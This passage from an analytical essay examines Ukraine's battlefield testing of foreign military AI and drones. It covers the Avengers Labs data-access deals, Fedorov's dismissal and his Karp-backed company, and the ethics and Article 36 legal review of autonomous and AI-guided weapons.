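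Winners still had to wait for Ukraine's export-control procedures, which the Ukrainian ministry expected to take a few weeks. Livingstone (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine had shared combat data for training AI with allies before, but had not given a foreign country access to the training platform. Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, therefore slightly overstated the arrangement when he called it "world-first access to real battlefield data".

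Singsit (2026) reports in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* that Denmark followed in November with a letter of intent on AI and data for defence. The Danish military's new AI centre signed an access agreement with Ukraine's defence ministry, according to Teige (2026) in *Danish Military Joins Ukraine’s AI Lab*. Britain had arranged access for companies, whereas the Danish partner was part of the armed forces.

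### Fedorov's dismissal

Fedorov had left office by the time Britain signed. Svyrydenko had resigned at Zelensky's request, which automatically dissolved the cabinet, and on 15 July Zelensky announced that Fedorov would not be in the new government.

Zelensky's stated reason was Fedorov's months-long conflict with General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief. In the spring an adviser to Fedorov publicly condemned an armoured assault near Pokrovsk with heavy losses, and the unit that carried it out told the adviser to enlist. Fedorov also wanted to assess military operations exclusively on data from DELTA and similar systems. Syrskyi's supporters raised the serious objection that this ignored battlefield conditions the systems do not record.

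Officials also complained that mobilisation reforms were too slow. Fedorov answered the next day that Syrskyi and the General Staff, which oversees the recruitment centres, had sabotaged the reforms. He accused Syrskyi of distributing weapons unfairly among units, of avoiding responsibility for mistakes and of demanding his dismissal (Nieczypor, 2026, *Zelensky vs Fedorov*).

Nieczypor, of the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, thinks the main reason was money. In March the General Staff had lost its power to specify which drone or manufacturer it wanted, and the state now bought drones based on combat results. Fedorov planned to extend the system to other weapons, which threatened companies that relied on friends in the General Staff. Nieczypor also thinks Zelensky wanted to remove a rival, and writes that a June poll put public trust in Fedorov above trust in the president. Chatham House's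 *How the dismissal of Ukraine’s popular defence minister backfired for Zelenskyy* (2026) cites the same polling institute but gives 50 per cent for Fedorov and 61 to 62 per cent for Zelensky. But Fedorov's rating had risen by 12 points in six months, so he could have worried the president without being ahead.

Several thousand people protested in Kyiv and other cities on 16 July, and several officers announced their resignations, including a deputy commander of the air force. The protests continued, and on 22 July Zelensky dismissed Syrskyi too and replaced him with Mykhailo Drapatyi, whom many saw as Fedorov's ally. The quarrel no longer prevented Fedorov from returning to the ministry, but Zelensky offered him other posts instead, which Fedorov declined. Zelensky's offer lends some support to the theory that he feared a rival.

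On 18 August Fedorov called for wartime elections and accused the political system of a "crisis of governance". The next day parliament confirmed Yevhenii Khmara as defence minister by 312 votes to two, with 20 abstentions, Gwara Media (2026) reported. Khmara had led a special operations centre of Ukraine's security service that took part in long-range drone attacks on Russia. He had to give up military service to take the post.

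Kyiv's policy towards foreign firms has changed little under Khmara. The British declaration came five days after his confirmation, and the September competition and the Danish agreement followed. The large September trial of drones with last-stage guidance also took place during his tenure.

### The company with Karp

On 1 September Fedorov announced a defence-technology company with Karp as its leading investor. They had met at Palantir's Washington office the day before. Karp said the company would turn what Fedorov's team knew about "the art of war" into a product for allies (Ivanyshyn, 2026, *Ukraine's former Defense Minister Fedorov to open defense tech company*). According to the press release, further details would come later.

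Fedorov was also seeking American money for a defence investment fund and was going to advise Italy's Ministry of Defence, Defense News reported. Although he no longer spoke for the government, he proposed that Ukraine help the United States develop drones in exchange for Patriot interceptors.

Fedorov's close work with Palantir while in office raises the conflict-of-interest question. He had been in contact with Karp since 2022. In 2026 Palantir helped build the Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on Palantir's infrastructure. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use the platform, which is separate from Avengers Labs, to train models, chiefly for recognising enemy drones. In May, less than four months before Karp became his investor, Fedorov met Karp again and then said that Ukraine was working with Palantir on AI for analysing air attacks, processing intelligence and planning strikes deep inside Russia.

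None of this shows that Fedorov favoured Palantir in the hope of a later reward. Fedorov says that Karp called when news of the dismissal broke to suggest that they "do something together", and that he asked to return to the subject later. Fedorov lost his post abruptly, and Palantir had supplied Ukraine since the first summer of the war, when the country obviously needed the software.

Fedorov's inside knowledge is a more immediate concern. A defence minister learns what the army plans to buy, where rival products fail and what their makers charge. A new company could use that information, which its competitors lack, to choose its first product. It might also ask officials who recently worked for him for trials through Brave1 or access to Avengers Labs. None of the ministry's four listed criteria would exclude it. The risk of favouritism is reduced because Fedorov has fallen out with the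 president and because combat results now carry more weight than contacts in drone purchases. But his own reforms introduced those purchasing rules, and few people know better how to do well under them.

His advisory role in Italy raises a similar problem, since a government he advises on defence technology might also become a customer. But the role could reassure Europeans who fear that he is taking Ukraine's expertise to America.

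Semafor's *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm* (2026) describes that fear. European countries have become Ukraine's main supporters since Donald Trump cut off American aid, and they approved a €90 billion package in 2026. Several of them named access to Ukrainian information and technology as one of the benefits, but American firms may now receive some of that expertise. Many European governments are also trying to rely less on Palantir. The headline goes further than the announcement, which named Karp rather than Palantir as the investor, though this distinction may not reassure European officials.

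Fedorov came closest to answering both concerns when he said that "Ukraine will be the priority for me" and promised to build technologies that would strengthen Ukraine and help its allies. This statement of loyalty does not settle whether he will keep out of dealings with his former ministry, or what he may do with information he learned there. For the Europeans, the British and Danish agreements are probably worth more, because they give two European countries access to Ukraine's data through its government, regardless of what Fedorov sells.

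## Does Ukraine's consent make the testing legitimate?

Ukrainian officials have made their case for the trials piecemeal, in speeches, interviews and regulations. Put together, it runs roughly as follows.

1. A state under attack may defend itself. "We did not choose to fight a war," the defence minister wrote in the foreword to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's 2024 report on humanitarian law.
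2. That state decides which weapons and companies enter its territory. This premise is an inference from policy, chiefly from the permits that foreign military goods need.
3. Ukraine invites the firms, sets the terms and can refuse. Reznikov issued the invitation in 2022. The rest is an inference from the government's rules, such as the licence conditions for battlefield data.
4. Ukraine gains from the exchange. Fedorov called the data offer "a win-win approach".
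5. Therefore the firms do not exploit Ukraine. This too is an inference, from the way officials present the programme.

The first premise holds, because the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, and Russia's invasion was an armed attack. But that right does not permit the use of any weapon, and Kyiv does not claim that it does. The same foreword says that "law must not vanish at war".

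However, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a boat owner demands a drowning man's house in exchange for rescuing him. The man agrees and is better off than if the boat had never come, yet the owner has exploited him. And even if the firms treat Ukraine fairly, they and the Ukrainian army may wrong someone else.

### Can Ukraine really refuse?

The third premise depends on Ukraine being able to do without any particular firm. In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) doubt that states in general still can. Traditional arms manufacturers delivered weapons, but a company such as Palantir keeps control of the software an army uses to interpret its intelligence, and its market value may depend on how well it seems to be doing in the war. The article describes this as a shift of sovereign authority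 from states to companies, and cites analysts who fear that such firms could change allegiance if there were more money elsewhere.

If this is right, a government can consent freely at first and gradually lose the ability to withdraw its consent. The best reply, from the same article, is that Ukraine built DELTA partly to keep control of these functions, and Bienvenue and colleagues accept that it has retained some sovereign control as a result. The ban on downloading images from Avengers Labs also suggests that Ukraine has kept some control.

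The objection is therefore stronger in some cases than in others. Ukraine could return Diehl's robot without much trouble, but replacing a platform that many agencies or developers rely on would be much harder. The Brave1 Dataroom still runs on Palantir's infrastructure.

### Consent given out of desperation

Russia created Ukraine's emergency, not the firms, so they are not coercing Kyiv when they offer help. They could still exploit the emergency to get terms that Ukraine would otherwise reject. That danger was greatest in the chaotic first months of the war. Kyiv's bargaining position has clearly improved since then, but outsiders cannot judge individual deals while the contracts remain unpublished.

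Defenders of the policy can reply that refusing help would leave Ukraine worse off. This is a good answer to the claim that desperation makes consent worthless, since acting on that claim would deny weapons to the countries that most need them. But it doesn't justify every condition attached to the help. A firm can usually test its prototype at home first, disclose the failures, accept liability for defects and still supply the prototype to Ukraine.

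UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, includes a blunter version of the survival argument. The outlet shares its name with the state's fundraising platform and may not be independent of the government, though the article gives critics a fair amount of space. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told the outlet that "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible", and that humanitarian law will always clash with this to some extent. This is a plausible prediction of how threatened states will act, but it does not show that acting that way is permissible.

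### The soldiers who operate the prototypes

An army can issue a new weapon without each soldier's consent, but it owes soldiers reasonable care because a prototype may explode early or fail when its crew depends on it.

For most of the war, Ukraine had no proper legal procedure for sending new products to combat units. In April 2026, *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026), from Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP, said that without one their arrival had been "unsystematic and uncontrolled". The government had just adopted a procedure, Resolution No. 489. According to a summary by the law firm Asters, *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), the ministry may now buy a small quantity of a new product from a Ukrainian or foreign manufacturer and send it to chosen units for "experimental combat use". A report then assesses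 whether the product performed as its maker declared and whether the army should adopt it. This makes a trial easier to trace, but the summary doesn't mention any right for a unit to decline.

Soldiers disagree about how much to leave to software. Articles of War's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* (2025) quotes one drone pilot who feared that Russia would overtake Ukraine in autonomous drones and would "not care how many innocent people they kill". Another pilot insisted that a person must identify the target before the software takes over. The commander of a reconnaissance unit in the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade thought AI might outperform tired or inexperienced people at detection, but found it "probably unwise to entrust human lives to an algorithm".

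Three interviews cannot show what Ukrainian soldiers think, let alone civilians. The June 2026 poll on trust in Fedorov cannot show this either, since people may trust a minister for many reasons. A survey would need questions about the trials themselves, preferably with separate questions for drones that follow a pilot's choice and drones that make the choice themselves.

### Civilians

A government can accept some risks on its citizens' behalf. Ukraine's government has a real mandate to do so, but that mandate is ageing. When Fedorov called for a national election in August 2026, the country had not held one since 2019. Whatever its mandate, no government can waive the protection that the laws of war give civilians against indiscriminate attacks, whether by the enemy or by their own army. Kyiv has even less authority to accept risks for Russian civilians within reach of Ukrainian drones,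 who have no vote in Ukraine.

Near the front, Russia is partly responsible for the difficulty. Articles of War reports that Russian troops have attacked in civilian cars. A model that has learned from such attacks may treat a family's car as a target, while a model that ignores civilian cars will miss some assaults. The same article puts the strike rate of small attack drones at 30 to 50 per cent without AI and around 80 per cent with it. Fewer stray drones would be good for civilians, but a strike rate measures only how often drones hit their targets, whether or not those targets were chosen correctly.

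People who appear in the data have not agreed to much either. The ministry removes identifying information from the images in Avengers Labs, which helps. Clearview AI's face-recognition software, which Ukraine has used to identify Russian soldiers and the dead, is harder to defend on this point. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Ukraine's battle-tested tech* (2024) notes that Canada's privacy commissioner found that the company broke privacy law by collecting people's photographs from social media. The same article asks whether anyone holds foreign companies accountable for the data they gather on Ukrainians, and warns that companies may later sell what they developed in Ukraine to states that oppress their own people. Those people would be harmed partly as a result of the trials, and Kyiv cannot consent for them.

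### Enemy soldiers and the strike near Bakhmut

Russian soldiers are lawful targets while they fight. No army asks its enemy's permission to use a new weapon, so their lack of consent is not by itself an objection to the trials. But Ukraine may not use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and it may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Drone attacks can comply with the second rule if someone is watching. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says its forces have used drones to capture enemy soldiers.

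UNITED24 Media describes an attack near Bakhmut, about two years before its article, in which Ukrainian forces sent ten AI-controlled quadcopters towards Russian positions with no human oversight after launch. "There is no connection to the drone at all," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone engineer who told New Scientist about the attack. "Everything it sees will be killed." Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

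According to UNITED24 Media, Kokhanovskyy's account is still the only evidence that fully autonomous weapons have killed soldiers. It comes from one man, who works in the industry that makes such drones. Other claims are less detailed. Ukraine said in 2023 that drones without human oversight had hit Russian targets, and the commander Yaroslav Honcha told Nature that Ukraine already ran "fully robotic operations", as The Ploughshares Monitor notes. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the inspection afterwards could show what the drones had struck, but not whether either soldier had been trying to surrender.

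UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the last stages of an interception. The same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the rules are an internal instruction, but then outsiders have no text they can use to check the Bakhmut strike, the interceptors that the ministry says destroy Shaheds autonomously, or a foreign firm's prototype.

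Hoskins thinks the requirement would achieve little anyway, because in practice operators come under pressure to defer to the machine, which makes the human check an illusion. This is a serious criticism of software that proposes targets faster than an officer can examine them. It is weaker against last-stage guidance, because the pilot has already picked the target.

### Who owes the weapons review?

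The laws of war require states to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, as quoted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. At each stage, a state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers need technical evidence to make this legal judgment. They cannot say whether an AI weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it fails to do so.

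Ukraine has been bound by the Protocol since 1989, as the Government of Ukraine's *Information of Ukraine* confirms. The war does not suspend the duty to review new weapons, because Article 36 applies in both peacetime and wartime (Buchan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). Some states wanted an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, so each state reviews its own.

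That leaves a gap when a private company brings a prototype to Ukraine, because Article 36 binds states, not companies. If the company's home government has neither commissioned nor bought the weapon, it may see nothing to review. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, although it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Ukraine owes a review once its own forces study or acquire the prototype, and it may be the first state to conduct one.

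Sanders (2023), in *Why Ukraine should not become a testing ground*, considers it unfair and unrealistic to leave the review of new weapons to a country fighting for its survival, though some states argue that only the country using a weapon has to review it. Sanders warns that suppliers may have a secondary interest in trying out their technology in a real war, at the risk of harming civilians and causing combatants unnecessary suffering. Sanders argues that the supplying states should check that a weapon can be used lawfully and train Ukrainians to use it that way, so that nobody field-tests new weapons "in someone else's backyard".

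Kyiv's best reply is that the testing takes place on its own territory and that it invited the firms. Sanders was also writing more than two years before Test in Ukraine, which normally starts with a proving ground. But the invitation does not resolve a concern about civilians and combatants. It also weakens the excuse that Ukraine is too hard-pressed to review weapons, because a government that can run an application website, a grant scheme and an import procedure for foreign firms can add a legal check. Sanders does not want the aid to stop, and supplying governments could do their part by making a review a condition of the export licence.

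If a test goes wrong, most of the legal risk falls on Ukrainians. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a set of guidelines for Ukraine's forces, says that the state is responsible for violations by its troops, and that operators and commanders may face prosecution. It adds that existing law does not specify how to divide responsibility among operators, commanders and manufacturers. A soldier could be prosecuted for a strike that went wrong because of an error in a foreign company's code.

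### How Ukraine reviews new weapons

In 2024 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence was designing a formal review as part of its weapons procurement. A commission of a lawyer, a doctor and a weapons specialist would check a weapon first against treaty bans and restrictions, then against the general principles of humanitarian law. It could reject the weapon or set limits on its use. The ministry expected to adopt the necessary legal act before the end of that year.

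Meanwhile its Legal Department reviewed weapons case by case. It approved three anti-infantry explosive devices, the PVP-50, PVP-100 and PVP-200, on condition that an operator sets them off by remote control and that they cannot take a victim-triggered detonator. This was a proper review, and it set a real limit based on whether an operator or the victim's movement causes the explosion. Autonomous drones raise a similar question.

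It is not clear that the formal system for reviewing weapons ever came into force. The Ukrainian government's 2026 submission to the UN lists the acts through which it applies humanitarian law, and none of them covers weapons review, though the list may be incomplete. Resolution No. 489 would have been a natural place to require a legal review, but Asters' summary of it describes price calculations, sanctions assurances and combat reports, and no such review. According to the summary, officials entering a product in the military's supply catalogue may not demand documents beyond those listed in the procedure, which could leave a reviewer unable to insist on a company's test data.

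The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* is more reassuring. It says that Brave1 assesses every project for compliance with humanitarian law, with help from lawyers and ethicists. But it cites no document for this, and its figures for Brave1 are doubtful. It counts just over 70 funded projects by early 2025, while Ukrinform reported more than 540 grants at about the same time. Brave1 may well consult lawyers, but that doesn't show that they carry out the review that Article 36 requires.

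The volume of new weapons is also a problem. The ministry approved more than 1,300 new Ukrainian-made models in 2025, over 550 of them unmanned aircraft, according to UNN's *Over 1,300 new Ukrainian-made weapons approved for use in 2025* (2025). That is about five every working day, not counting foreign prototypes. Many must be simple variants that need only a brief review, so a sensible commission would spend most of its time on the few that choose or follow targets. Geneva Call recommends that every autonomous system have a working emergency shutdown and undergo an Article 36 review before combat use, but its guidelines are not binding.

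### Weapons that change after the review

A lawyer can examine a shell once and rely on the result for years, but a drone's target-recognition model may change with every update. When developers retrain the model to recognise a new kind of camouflage, they change numbers inside it that also affect how it classifies everything else. It may then find more tanks but also mistake more tractors for targets, and the lawyer's conclusion about the old version may no longer hold.

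An army may need to repeat a weapon's legal review after modifying it, as Articles of War's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* explains. Ukraine updates its drones so often that a full review each time would probably either stop the updates or become a formality. Lawyers, soldiers and engineers met in Kyiv on 15 April 2026 at the Red Cross committee's invitation to discuss this problem, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026).

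One practical compromise would be to approve a weapon within stated limits. Each update would have to pass the same set of test images, including many of civilian vehicles and surrendering soldiers. A new class of target or a new degree of autonomy would require another legal review. Avengers Labs already has much of the material for these tests.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on AI as a basis for targeting decisions. It argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it and are using the battlefield as the testing ground. Simulations and trials reveal only some of the ways AI fails, and engineers often cannot explain why a system produced a given result. An attacker who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot take the precautions that the law requires, whether or not anyone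 comes to harm. The briefing is not about Ukraine's programme and does not cover fully autonomous weapons, on which Human Rights Watch has separately called for a treaty.

Ukraine has a strong argument against the moratorium. Russia is developing the same technology and would probably not observe one, and a Ukrainian unit without AI guidance would lose more drones to jamming. Ukraine can also argue that some faults only show up in combat. Human Rights Watch partly allows for this, since it objects to learning on the battlefield "as a substitute" for establishing beforehand how a system behaves.

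The amount of testing a weapon needs before it is used in combat should depend on what it does. It is reasonable to use an interceptor against real Shahed drones once it has worked reliably on a range, since the main danger to civilians is falling debris. Software that searches for infantry needs far more testing, because a mistake can kill a farmer or a surrendering soldier.
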